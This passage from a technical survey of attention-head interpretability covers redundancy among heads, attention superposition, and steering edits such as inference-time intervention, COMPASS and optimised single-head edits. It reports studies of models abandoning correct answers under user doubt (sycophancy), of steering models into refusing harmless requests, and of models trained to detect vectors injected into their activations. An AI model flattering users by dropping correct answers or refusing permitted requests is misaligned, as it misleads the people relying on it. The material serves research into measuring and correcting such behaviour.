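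The five induction heads and the other 25 heads overlap in a different way. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, which is 39 percentage points more than the effect of removing all 30. This excess is mostly evidence against redundancy, although Wang treats departures from additivity in general as a sign of it. If the two groups were interchangeable, removing either one would reduce the gain only slightly. Instead, removing either one destroys most of the gain, as we would expect if the induction heads need the information that previous-token heads record. In the earlier formula $s = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$, with groups in place of single heads, $\gamma$ is about +0.39. Part of the overlap may also be a ceiling effect, since removing heads can't destroy much more than 100% of the gain.

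In GPT-2 medium the relation between the groups is reversed. Removing the five induction heads destroys only 4.7% of the gain, while removing the 42 other heads in their community destroys 75.4%. Removing all 47 destroys 93.4%, so once the others are gone, removing the induction heads destroys another 18 percentage points. Ablating only the induction heads would therefore understate their importance.

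The results for two other models are harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is no longer a small group. In GPT-Neo, intervening on random sets of the same size from outside the community destroyed 63.5% of the gain, and Wang reports that model as a caveat instead of as evidence.

Another test for redundancy is to stop the other heads from responding. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has read "Aunt Sally" once and has to complete a second "Aunt". They scaled an internal feature for the names of aunts and uncles, but only where it entered the attention calculations of selected heads. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads,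 fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating. If so, the behaviour depends on fewer heads than the first result suggested.

### When a head is the wrong unit

Attributing behaviour to heads assumes that heads are natural parts of the computation. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the residual stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, and many ways of splitting the computation among heads produce the same sum.

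A task can fix the total that two heads contribute without fixing each head's share. Suppose a model needs to move 1.0 units of some quantity from one position to another. The first head could attend to the source with a weight of 0.8 and write 0.5 units per unit of attention, contributing 0.4, while the second attends with a weight of 0.3 and writes 2.0 units per unit of attention, contributing 0.6. The heads could also reach 1.0 with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.9, writing 0.5 and 1.0 units per unit of attention, in which case they contribute 0.1 and 0.9.

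*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this idea in transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the models represent them in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. Some heads specialised in one factor, but others combined to handle a single factor or contributed to several, even though the factors were represented separately. The outcome depended on the process that generated the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

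To solve this, the paper combines the heads' attention patterns with what they write into one factor's subspace, and calls the result *effective subspace attention*. This recovered the computation that theory predicts, even where the individual attention patterns made no sense. So a model can have a flat head profile and still perform a precise, simple computation.

Spreading a function across heads in this way is usually called *attention superposition*. In the two-head model of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the heads attend to different tokens and solve the task perfectly through interference between their outputs. In a preliminary 2025 update, Anthropic's interpretability team reported significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models, and of attention representations extending across layers. The team asked readers to treat these results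 like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting, so the results deserve less weight than a finished study.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approach the question by dividing up a model's weights without regard to heads. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

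The pieces are trained so that each input requires as few as possible, and removing the others should change the output little, even in the most damaging combinations. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One query piece and one key piece together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A behaviour that depends on a few such pieces could have a broad head profile and still have a short description. However, the model is very small, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to large models.

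The reverse also happens, and one head can serve several functions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours:

- It connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776".
- It connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split.
- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width.

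To check whether the three behaviours are distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in each.

Another head, which earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions, gave one continuous cloud. None of its strongest examples in general text was a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, broader function, which is to retrieve content that the model has marked as relevant, though they aren't fully convinced. They use the clusters to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because two behaviours may differ along directions that have no effect on attention.

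A head with several functions can still dominate one behaviour, so it doesn't flatten a profile by itself. Its effect is diluted if the prompts mix the behaviours it serves. Removing it damages all of them, so it can fail a specificity test even when it is essential to the behaviour under study.

Attribution by feature can separate these cases. Kamath and colleagues measure how much a source feature at one position contributes to a target feature at another position in the next layer. The part of this connection that runs through attention is a sum over heads:

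$$\sum_h a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big)\,A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions in the residual stream. $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The expression in brackets measures how much a head writes in the target's direction when it reads the source's direction.

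Suppose 40 heads contribute 0.03 each to a connection. No single contribution is large, but together they give the connection a strength of 1.2. A strong connection made up of many small contributions is the sign of one function split across heads. A head with several functions instead contributes to several unrelated connections.

In most of the examples Kamath and colleagues describe, a fairly small set of heads carried the important connections, so feature-level analysis doesn't always find a spread-out computation. The method requires a sparse autoencoder for every layer's residual stream, and each autoencoder loses some information.

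A few directions can account for a behaviour without being specific to it. Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream, selected for how strongly the model's heads read and write them and how much information about position they carry. This removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But the selected directions evidently serve far more than induction, because deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text. The increase was 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.51 for removing the whole community of 30 heads, and a severe 8.6 nats in Pythia-6.9B.

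### The detection of steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) looked for a few heads responsible for a behaviour they had trained, and didn't find them. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector for a concept, such as "London", to their residual stream. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for 121 concepts it had not seen in training and raised no false alarms on unmodified runs.

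They studied the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 heads each. They added the vector at layer 28 and ablated the heads that contributed most at each later layer. Ablating the top five heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

In a second experiment, they held the attention outputs of whole layers at their values from a run without the vector. The table averages the detection probability over the three concepts they tested (anger, fear and love). The last column gives the share of the vector's effect that disappeared.

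| Layers with frozen attention | Detection probability | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | – |
| 29–30 | 0.486 | 41% |
| 29–34 | 0.446 | 58% |
| 29–37 | 0.416 | 71% |
| 29–41 | 0.373 | 89% |
| No vector added | 0.348 | – |

Detection doesn't depend on a small group of heads within a single layer, because removing the top five would have broken it. MLP layers alone don't produce it either, since freezing attention removes most of the effect. The second experiment also shows that the measurements can register a loss, so a lack of signal probably doesn't explain the first result.

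Several other causes remain possible:

- **Redundancy.** Five heads are almost a third of one layer, but only 2.4% of the 208 heads in layers 29 to 41. Heads in the other layers could have compensated, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa themselves note that the result is consistent with self-repair.
- **A small group spread over several layers.** Five heads in five different layers could be essential together, although no ablation within one layer would remove more than one of them.
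- **Mixed prompts.** Different concepts may rely on different heads. Freezing layers 29 and 30 lowered the detection probability for "anger" from 0.723 to 0.535 but raised it for "fear" from 0.498 to 0.535.
- **An insensitive score.** A detection rate can miss graded effects, as accuracy does.

Heads may also be the wrong unit of analysis here. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the vectors for different concepts gradually turn towards one shared direction as they pass through the layers. A single linear map plus a constant, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the change in the final layer's residual stream for 28 new concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Adding the predicted change at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 for the normal steered run. Adding the original vector there gave only 0.326. Detection can therefore be described simply in terms of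 directions, even though the search over heads found no small group.

A stronger test of redundancy would be to remove the top five heads in each of the 13 later layers in the same run. A much larger drop than from removing 65 random heads in those layers would show that the top heads had been compensating for one another. A small drop would suggest that detection is spread over most of the heads.

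Wang's study is a better-controlled example of a diffuse effect, though it concerns MLP neurons rather than heads. Removing the 100 neurons in GPT-2 small whose outputs couple most strongly to the induction heads reduced the induction gain by 0.6%. Removing 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for matched random sets. The ranking finds relevant neurons, but no small set of them is critical.

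Even this result may include some redundancy. The first 100 neurons account for a loss of 0.006 percentage points each, while the last 700 of the 1,000 account for 0.023 each. If the effects added up and the ranking were accurate, the later neurons would matter less than the first ones. Either the neurons partly compensate for one another, or coupling in the weights poorly predicts the order of their effects.

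### An order for the tests

The compute figures below are for 100 pairs of prompts in a model with 1,024 heads, provided the researcher has saved every head's effect on every prompt.

| Test | Extra cost | Result that explains a flat profile |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate the profiles from two halves of the prompts | None | No correlation: too little signal |
| Correlate the profiles of different prompt formats | None | High within formats, low between them: mixed prompts |
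| Compare signed and absolute effects, then remove positive and negative heads separately | 200 forward passes | Large opposite changes: cancellation |
| Split the score into direct effects of heads and MLP layers | 200 forward passes | Mostly MLP layers: check the heads' total effects |
| Remove and restore the top 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 heads together, with the other heads free and then frozen | About 2,000 forward passes, plus random sets | Removing needs many more heads than restoring, or freezing cuts the number: redundancy |
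| Sum the heads' contributions to a feature or direction | A sparse autoencoder for each layer, or a direction from contrast pairs | A strong total from many small terms: a function split across heads |

The first two tests come before the others because their results affect all the rest. For example, if the prompts mix ten mechanisms, the top 100 heads will also be a mixture, and removing them together will show little about any one mechanism.

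A researcher can reasonably call a behaviour diffuse across heads if the profile is much the same on new prompts and in every format, the heads mostly push in the same direction, and their total effects are as flat as their direct effects. Removing and restoring the top heads should also give similar, slowly rising curves, and freezing the other heads should make little difference.

Profile B from the last section is diffuse by construction, so it shows what results to expect from a diffuse behaviour. Removing its top 100 heads would lower the score by 37.5%, and restoring them would recover 37.5%. For a random set of 100 heads, both figures would be about 10%. If a real behaviour gave these results, the last test in the table would still be worth running, because an effect spread over hundreds of heads may lie along a single direction in the residual stream.

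## Intervening on a small set of heads

When a few heads dominate a profile, the natural next step is to edit only those heads. The edit takes only a few lines of code, but it is much harder to show that its success depends on which heads are edited, because the same kind of edit sometimes works just as well on randomly chosen heads.

### Removing, scaling and shifting a head's output

To use ablation as an intervention, one replaces the head's output at every token, in both the prompt and the answer:

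$$z_h \leftarrow 0 \quad\text{or}\quad z_h \leftarrow \bar{z}_h$$

Here $\bar{z}_h$ is the head's average output. Setting the head's block of the output matrix, $W_O^h$, to zero has the same effect as the first version and needs no extra code while the model runs. Backup heads may take over for an ablated head, so ablation can fail as an intervention, just as it can mislead as a measurement.

Scaling multiplies the output by a constant:

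$$z_h \leftarrow \lambda z_h$$

A value of 0 removes the head, 1 leaves it intact, larger values amplify it, and negative values reverse it. Su and colleagues stopped a model from answering in French by using a negative value.

The third edit adds a vector to the output. The usual choice is the difference between two averages:

$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\,(\mu_h^{+} - \mu_h^{-})$$

The intervention adds the same vector, $\alpha W_O^h(\mu_h^{+} - \mu_h^{-})$, to the residual stream every time, whatever head $h$ has computed. Here $\mu_h^{+}$ is the head's average output on prompts that produce the behaviour, $\mu_h^{-}$ is its average output on contrasting prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

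Suppose a head's average output is (2, 1) on harmful requests and (0.1, 1) on harmless ones, and later layers use the first number to determine whether the model refuses. The difference between the averages is (1.9, 0).

| Edit | Output on harmful requests | Output on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scaling, $\lambda = 2$ | (4, 2) | (0.2, 2) |
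| Adding the difference, $\alpha = 1$ | (3.9, 1) | (2, 1) |

Scaling the head's output strengthens a signal that is already there, so it won't make the model refuse harmless requests. It also doubles the second number in the output, which has nothing to do with refusal. Adding the difference between the head's outputs on harmful and harmless requests makes its output on a harmless request match its normal output on a harmful one, so this edit can produce a behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

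In practice, the difference rarely isolates the behaviour. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locus* that it includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, even features unrelated to the behaviour. Their method, LocUS, restricts each head's vector to directions that the unembedding matrix links to relevant words, such as insults if the aim is to reduce toxicity.

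### Inference-time intervention

Most later work on steering heads follows inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wang and Veitch replicated it on Alpaca-7B and describe the procedure:

1. Take questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Follow each with a true or a false answer and then another, random question, and save every head's output at the last token.
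2. Train a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $u_h$. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's outputs along it.
4. While the model writes its answer, shift each selected head at every new token:

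$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

If $u_h$ is (0.8, −0.6), $\sigma_h$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 4, the edit adds (1.6, −1.2). Because the edit is scaled by $\sigma_h$, each selected head's output moves by four of its own standard deviations. Other methods multiply the raw difference between the averages, so a strength of 4 adds four times that difference.

Li and colleagues found that the edit made answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and that editing all 1,024 heads made the answers no more truthful than editing the 16. It was reasonable to read this as evidence that the model represents truthfulness in those 16 heads.

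### Choosing the number of heads and the strength

Researchers usually choose the number of heads and the strength of the edit by trying many combinations. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested 12 set sizes, from 1% of the heads to all of them, each at ten strengths. Success rose with both settings, levelled off and then fell. A weak edit does nothing, and a very strong one makes the model incoherent.

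With so many combinations, the best score is partly luck, as are the scores of the top heads in a ranking. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) avoids this by using three separate sets of questions. It computes the vectors and ranks the heads on one set, chooses the layers and the strength on a second set (300 questions), and runs the final configuration once on the test set.

Comparing sets of different sizes at the same $\alpha$ is also misleading, because more heads then add more to the residual stream in total. Dutta and colleagues therefore compare groups of layers at the same total dose:

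$$D = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \lVert W_O^h \sigma_h u_h \rVert$$

Suppose each head adds a vector of length 0.5 to the residual stream per unit of $\alpha$, and call the summed length of these vectors the dose. Eight heads at $\alpha = 10$ give a dose of 40, and two heads need $\alpha = 40$ to match it. In one experiment, Tallini and colleagues steered 42 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads instead of the residual stream at every layer, and raised the multiplier from 2 to 29.4 to keep the total the same. The dose is only a rough measure, because the vectors can partly cancel and a vector of the same length may have more effect in one layer than in another.

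Intervening on a small set of heads often requires a large change to each one. In one comparison by Dutta and colleagues, the strength chosen for Llama-3.1-8B was 15.66, which shifts the output of every selected head by more than 15 standard deviations. Later layers then receive outputs that the heads would never produce without the intervention.

### Measuring side effects

The simplest check is to read the edited model's answers or have another model grade them. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to grade each response for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency, and counted it as a success only if it got the top grade on all three. One human annotator agreed with these grades on 82% to 95% of the responses, depending on the question.

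General measures include accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These measures can give very different results. When Tallini and colleagues steered deepseek-7b against sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 57.0 to 14.9 and its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 51.4% to 51.3%. But its perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. A model only has to choose between answers on MMLU, so its accuracy may not reflect damage to its writing.

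KL divergence measures how far the edit moves the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones. It includes the intended change, so a low value suggests few side effects, but a high value could come from the intended change, side effects, or both.

An intervention also has side effects specific to the behaviour it targets, which general benchmarks won't show. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B factual questions and then expressed doubt about its answers. The model abandoned a correct answer in 21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 11%. An edit that made it less likely to change its answers would reduce both, so a researcher who counted only the abandoned answers would miss the drop in corrections.

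### Heads selected by patching, by probes and at random

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to select heads for steering. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, ranks heads by the patching score described earlier for long answers. They tested it on refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse in Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, using 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

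One experiment made Qwen refuse harmless requests by adding a difference of means at a small set of heads. Heads selected by patching scored 0.46, and those selected by a gradient estimate of patching scored 0.41. Heads ranked by zero ablation scored 0.27, and probe-selected heads scored 0.20, slightly below the 0.25 for random heads.

Each score is the average success rate over all 120 combinations of set size and strength. This includes many settings nobody would use, and ten in which every head is steered, so the ranking makes no difference. A higher average means steering works over a wider range of settings. Steering Qwen towards refusal worked best with 9% of the heads at strength 7, where it succeeded 94% of the time on the prompts used to select the heads.

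Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried two other edits as well. One replaces a head's output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts. The other, representation fine-tuning (ReFT), trains a small edit to produce the contrasting answers. Probe-selected heads had the highest score outright in five of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and edit:

| Model and behaviour | Edit | Patching | Probes | Random |
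|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, verse | Replace with the mean | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SOLAR, verse | Replace with the mean | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy | Replace with the mean | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, refusal | Add the difference | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo, refusal | ReFT | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Averaging the nine combinations of model and behaviour separately for each edit shows where patching helps:

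| Edit | Patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replace with the mean | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Patching has a clear advantage over probes only when the edit adds a difference of means. For replacement and ReFT, the average scores are nearly equal. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' own tests show a similar pattern. At least one of their three rankings significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons for the difference of means, 78% for replacement and 44% for ReFT. These tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 120 settings as independent observations, although all the settings use the same 50 prompts.

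How much the choice of heads matters also depends on the behaviour. Steering a random 3% of the heads could reduce sycophancy on all 50 test prompts, so a perfect score on that task isn't evidence that the selected heads are special. Verse was harder to produce, and only some combinations of number of heads and steering strength worked. On outside datasets, steering succeeded on 40–80% of prompts for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

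Steering every head at once with the unscaled difference of means (strength 1) often worked about as well as steering selected heads at a higher strength, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. It lowered MMLU scores only slightly, while steering the heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to cause the largest drops.

This contradicts the usual reason for editing only a few heads, that a narrower edit should have narrower side effects. A likely explanation is the higher strength used on the selected heads. Strength 1 shifts every head's output by the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, while strength 9 shifts a selected head's output nine times as far, probably outside its normal range.

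### Steering towards correct answers

*COMPASS* tests whether steering a few heads can make a model better at mathematics. Dutta and colleagues asked three models mathematics questions and graded their direct answers. For each head, they subtracted its average output before wrong answers from its average output before correct ones. They then selected the eight heads in the late layers for which adding the resulting vector would have the largest direct effect in favour of words that tend to begin correct answers.

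They compared these heads with eight selected by probe accuracy, as in inference-time intervention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Heads steered | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 42.4 | 76.2 | 55.2 |
| Selected by probes | 73.8 | 23.6 | 71.9 | 30.6 |
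| Selected by COMPASS | 83.7 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

The paper's text gives a lower baseline for Llama on MATH-500, 40.8%, but steering the probe-selected heads brings the score well below either baseline. The same kind of steering helps Llama on GSM8K. Dutta and colleagues tried only strengths between 8 and 32 for these heads, so weaker steering might have done less damage. If the range had included zero, the best result could not have been much worse than no steering.

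A comparison with random heads supports the selection, though the effect is small. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% when intervening on the selected heads and 41.1% when intervening on eight random heads from the same layers at the same strength, a difference of about 20 questions out of 500. Using a random vector at the selected heads gave 39.7%.

On GSM8K, steering only the highest-ranked head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering all eight. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the effect is concentrated in very few heads. But without results from steering other heads individually, we can't tell whether this one is unusual.

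The edit seems to make Llama show its working, and probably doesn't make it better at mathematics. The prompt includes "Give me the answer directly", but the steered model starts with a phrase such as "To find the total" and works the problem out. It scores 83.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 83.4% Llama reaches when prompted to work step by step. Dutta and colleagues ranked the selected heads by their effect on the first word, which largely determines whether the model shows its working. The steered model does have the practical advantage of using fewer tokens than the model prompted to reason step by step.

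In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and 22 heads on a number puzzle. The model combines six numbers to reach a target, always writes out its working, and can go back to an earlier step when it gets stuck. Near the end of the solution, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.94.

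Steering along such directions didn't reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues took directions from probes, from differences of means and from direct training on correct answers, and varied the number of heads, the strength, the sign and the position. In their comparison of head sets, the best results on 256 puzzles were:

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
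| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Direct training | 5 | 3 |

Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three wrong answers but made seven correct ones wrong. Heads selected by the difference of means did no better than random ones. The edits still changed the length of the model's solutions and how often it went back a step.

With 256 puzzles, the result for the difference of means is compatible with a true gain of up to about three percentage points, but not with a gain near the 17 points that COMPASS added for Llama on GSM8K. The two studies may not conflict. Llama could work out many of the problems but had been instructed not to show its working, so an edit could restore an ability it already had. The puzzle model had no such instruction. It is also tiny and trained on a single task, so the null result may not apply to large models.

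### Steering against sycophancy

Genadi and colleagues applied a method close to inference-time intervention to a different problem, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". They trained probes to recognise these reversals, used each probe's weights as the steering direction, and chose the number of heads and the steering strength by grid search. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers to TruthfulQA questions.

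| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions at attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions at attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The results for Llama are much stronger than those for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before the intervention and 31 of 90 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is hard to explain by chance, although picking the best settings from a grid may have inflated the drop.

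Gemma's accuracy after the user's challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. On the same reading, that is 18 more correct answers, ten of them on questions Gemma had first answered incorrectly. The edit therefore did more than make Gemma keep its first answers, but much of the benefit came from something other than resisting pressure.

The effect was weaker on other questions. Gemma's rate of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, where the written instruction did slightly better, at 58.3%.

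Genadi and colleagues compared their directions with random ones, and the results suggest that the direction matters, at least in Llama. They did not compare their heads with random heads, so we can't tell whether the probe picked better heads than chance would have.

### Optimised edits to random heads

Wang and Veitch tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They first repeated inference-time intervention with its 16 probe-selected heads and with 16 random sets of 16 heads each. The selected heads scored much higher on a measure combining truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

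This comparison is not entirely fair, because the same activations determine both which heads to select and which vector to add. If true and false answers barely differ in a head's output, the head's probe is inaccurate and its difference of means is mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because they received poor vectors. To separate the effect of the choice of heads from the effect of the vectors, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads.

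They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers to the same question. If $\pi$ is the probability that the edited model gives to an answer and $\pi_0$ is the original probability, training minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $y^{+}$ is the true answer and $y^{-}$ the false one. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the edit should make the true answer about 150 times as probable relative to the false one as it was before. Having a target stops training from pushing the two answers apart without limit, which could damage the rest of the model's writing.

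In each edited layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\langle a, z\rangle \sum_{h\in S} W_O^h b_h$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $b_h$ is a trained vector for each head $h$ in $S$, and $z$ is the stacked outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The factor $\langle a, z\rangle$ sets the intervention's strength at the current token. Inference-time intervention has the same form but uses a fixed strength and an untrained vector.

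As a benchmark for the best achievable result, Wang and Veitch trained an edit of this kind with no restriction on the heads, which amounts to a light fine-tuning of every layer's output matrix. It was far better than inference-time intervention. They then restricted the edit to smaller sets:

| Heads edited | Result of the optimised edit |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 | Nearly perfect combination of truthful and informative answers |
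| 16 selected by probes | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 chosen at random | Often just as good |
| One chosen at random, 24 tried | As good as editing all heads in 5 of 24 cases |

None of the five successful single heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 heads are typical, about a fifth of the model's heads, or roughly 200, could each control truthfulness alone. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430.

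A rough calculation suggests how an arbitrary head could do this. Each head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If that subspace is randomly oriented, the highest cosine similarity the head's output can have with a given target direction is about $\sqrt{128/4096} \approx 0.18$. The head can still push the stream one unit towards the target by writing a vector of length 5.7, most of it in directions that may not matter for the answer. Training can find such a vector, but a difference of means from a head that carries no relevant information would point that way only by chance.

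The single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all the heads in that layer through the factor $\langle a, z\rangle$, so it is also less local than its name suggests.

These results show that a successful edit at some place in the model doesn't establish that the behaviour is located there. If edits to many different heads give the same control, success at one of them doesn't distinguish it from the others, even if that edit works as well as fine-tuning.

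Selecting heads can still matter for simple edits that involve no training. The 16 probe-selected heads worked better than random heads with the difference of means, so someone who plans to use that edit should use those heads, whatever the reason for their advantage. Similarly, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that selecting heads by patching helped most with the untrained difference of means and least with ReFT.

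Not all heads are interchangeable, since optimised edits to a single head did not match editing all heads for 19 of the 24 heads tested. The probe-selected heads also kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability, instead of the text it generated. They did not test whether the model's truthfulness depends on the selected heads, which would require removing them.

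### Evidence to collect before choosing a head-level edit

A head profile provides candidates for an edit. To decide whether to edit those heads, one has to compare the actual edit with its alternatives, on prompts that played no part in selecting the heads, the vectors or the strength:

- **The same edit at matched random heads.** The strength needs separate tuning for each set, because random heads may need a larger push. If the edit involves training, each random set needs the same training.
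- **A random vector of the same length at the selected heads.** If it has a similar effect, the edit may work by disturbing the model in general.
- **The same kind of edit at every head, a vector added to the residual stream, and a written instruction.** If one of these does as well with no more damage, the head ranking isn't worth the trouble.
- **Side effects at equal success.** One method at full strength and another at half strength can't be compared on damage alone. It is better to tune each until it changes the behaviour by the same amount, and then compare fluency, perplexity, general accuracy and the opposite behaviour, such as accepting a valid correction.

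The test set also has to be large enough to detect the effect. If the conditions use different questions, an 80% chance of detecting a drop like Gemma's, from 40.7% to 34.4%, requires about 900 initially correct answers per condition. Gemma's first answer was right only a little over half the time, so each condition needs roughly 1,700 questions. Using the same questions in every condition can reduce that number considerably.

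Anyone ablating heads should remove them together and check that the behaviour does not return, since backup heads can restore it. For a steering edit, it doesn't matter much whether the model normally needs the selected heads, as long as the edit works better than the alternatives. On TruthfulQA, Llama abandons 25.0% of its correct answers with the sycophancy edit, compared with 37.5% with a written instruction. On MMLU the two work about equally well, and the instruction doesn't require access to the model's activations.

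## Intervening when the effect is spread over many components

When many heads each contribute a little to a behaviour, one edit to the residual stream can affect all their contributions. This works if the contributions point in roughly the same direction.

### How small contributions add up

Suppose each of 200 heads writes a vector of length 0.15, with a component of 0.015 along a direction $\hat v$ that later layers read. If each unit along $\hat v$ adds one logit to the score, the heads together contribute 200 × 0.015 = 3.0 logits. Removing one head lowers the score by 0.015 logits, and removing 16 lowers it by 0.24.

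If the remaining parts of the 200 heads' outputs point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum has length about 2.1 (√200 × 0.149). The cosine similarity with $\hat v$ is therefore 0.1 for each head's output but 0.82 for the sum of the outputs. This means a direction can be easy to find in the residual stream even when it is very hard to detect in any one head's output.

Removing it takes a single operation:

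$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token position. The edit removes all 3.0 units, along with anything else other components wrote in that direction.

On a single prompt some direction always works, at least for small changes, because the gradient of the score gives one. The important test is whether the same direction works on other prompts. Suppose there are ten prompt formats, and the heads write 3.0 units along a different direction for each, with all ten directions orthogonal. The average over all formats has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each of the ten directions. Removing that average direction leaves 2.7 of the 3.0 units along each format's own direction.

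The layer of the edit also matters. If 120 of the 200 heads come after it, they still write their 1.8 units along $\hat v$, so one may have to remove the direction at every layer. If 110 heads each write 0.015 along $\hat v$ and 90 each write 0.015 against it, the total is only 0.3, so removing the direction hardly changes the behaviour, though adding a vector along $\hat v$ still could.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

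The usual choice of vector is the difference of means from the last section, computed on the whole stream instead of one head's output. The edit adds it at a chosen strength:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses 128 prompts that show the behaviour and 128 that don't. With that many prompts, finding $v$ takes 256 forward passes plus a search over layers and strengths, without scoring any heads. The edit then requires a few thousand extra additions per token while the model runs.

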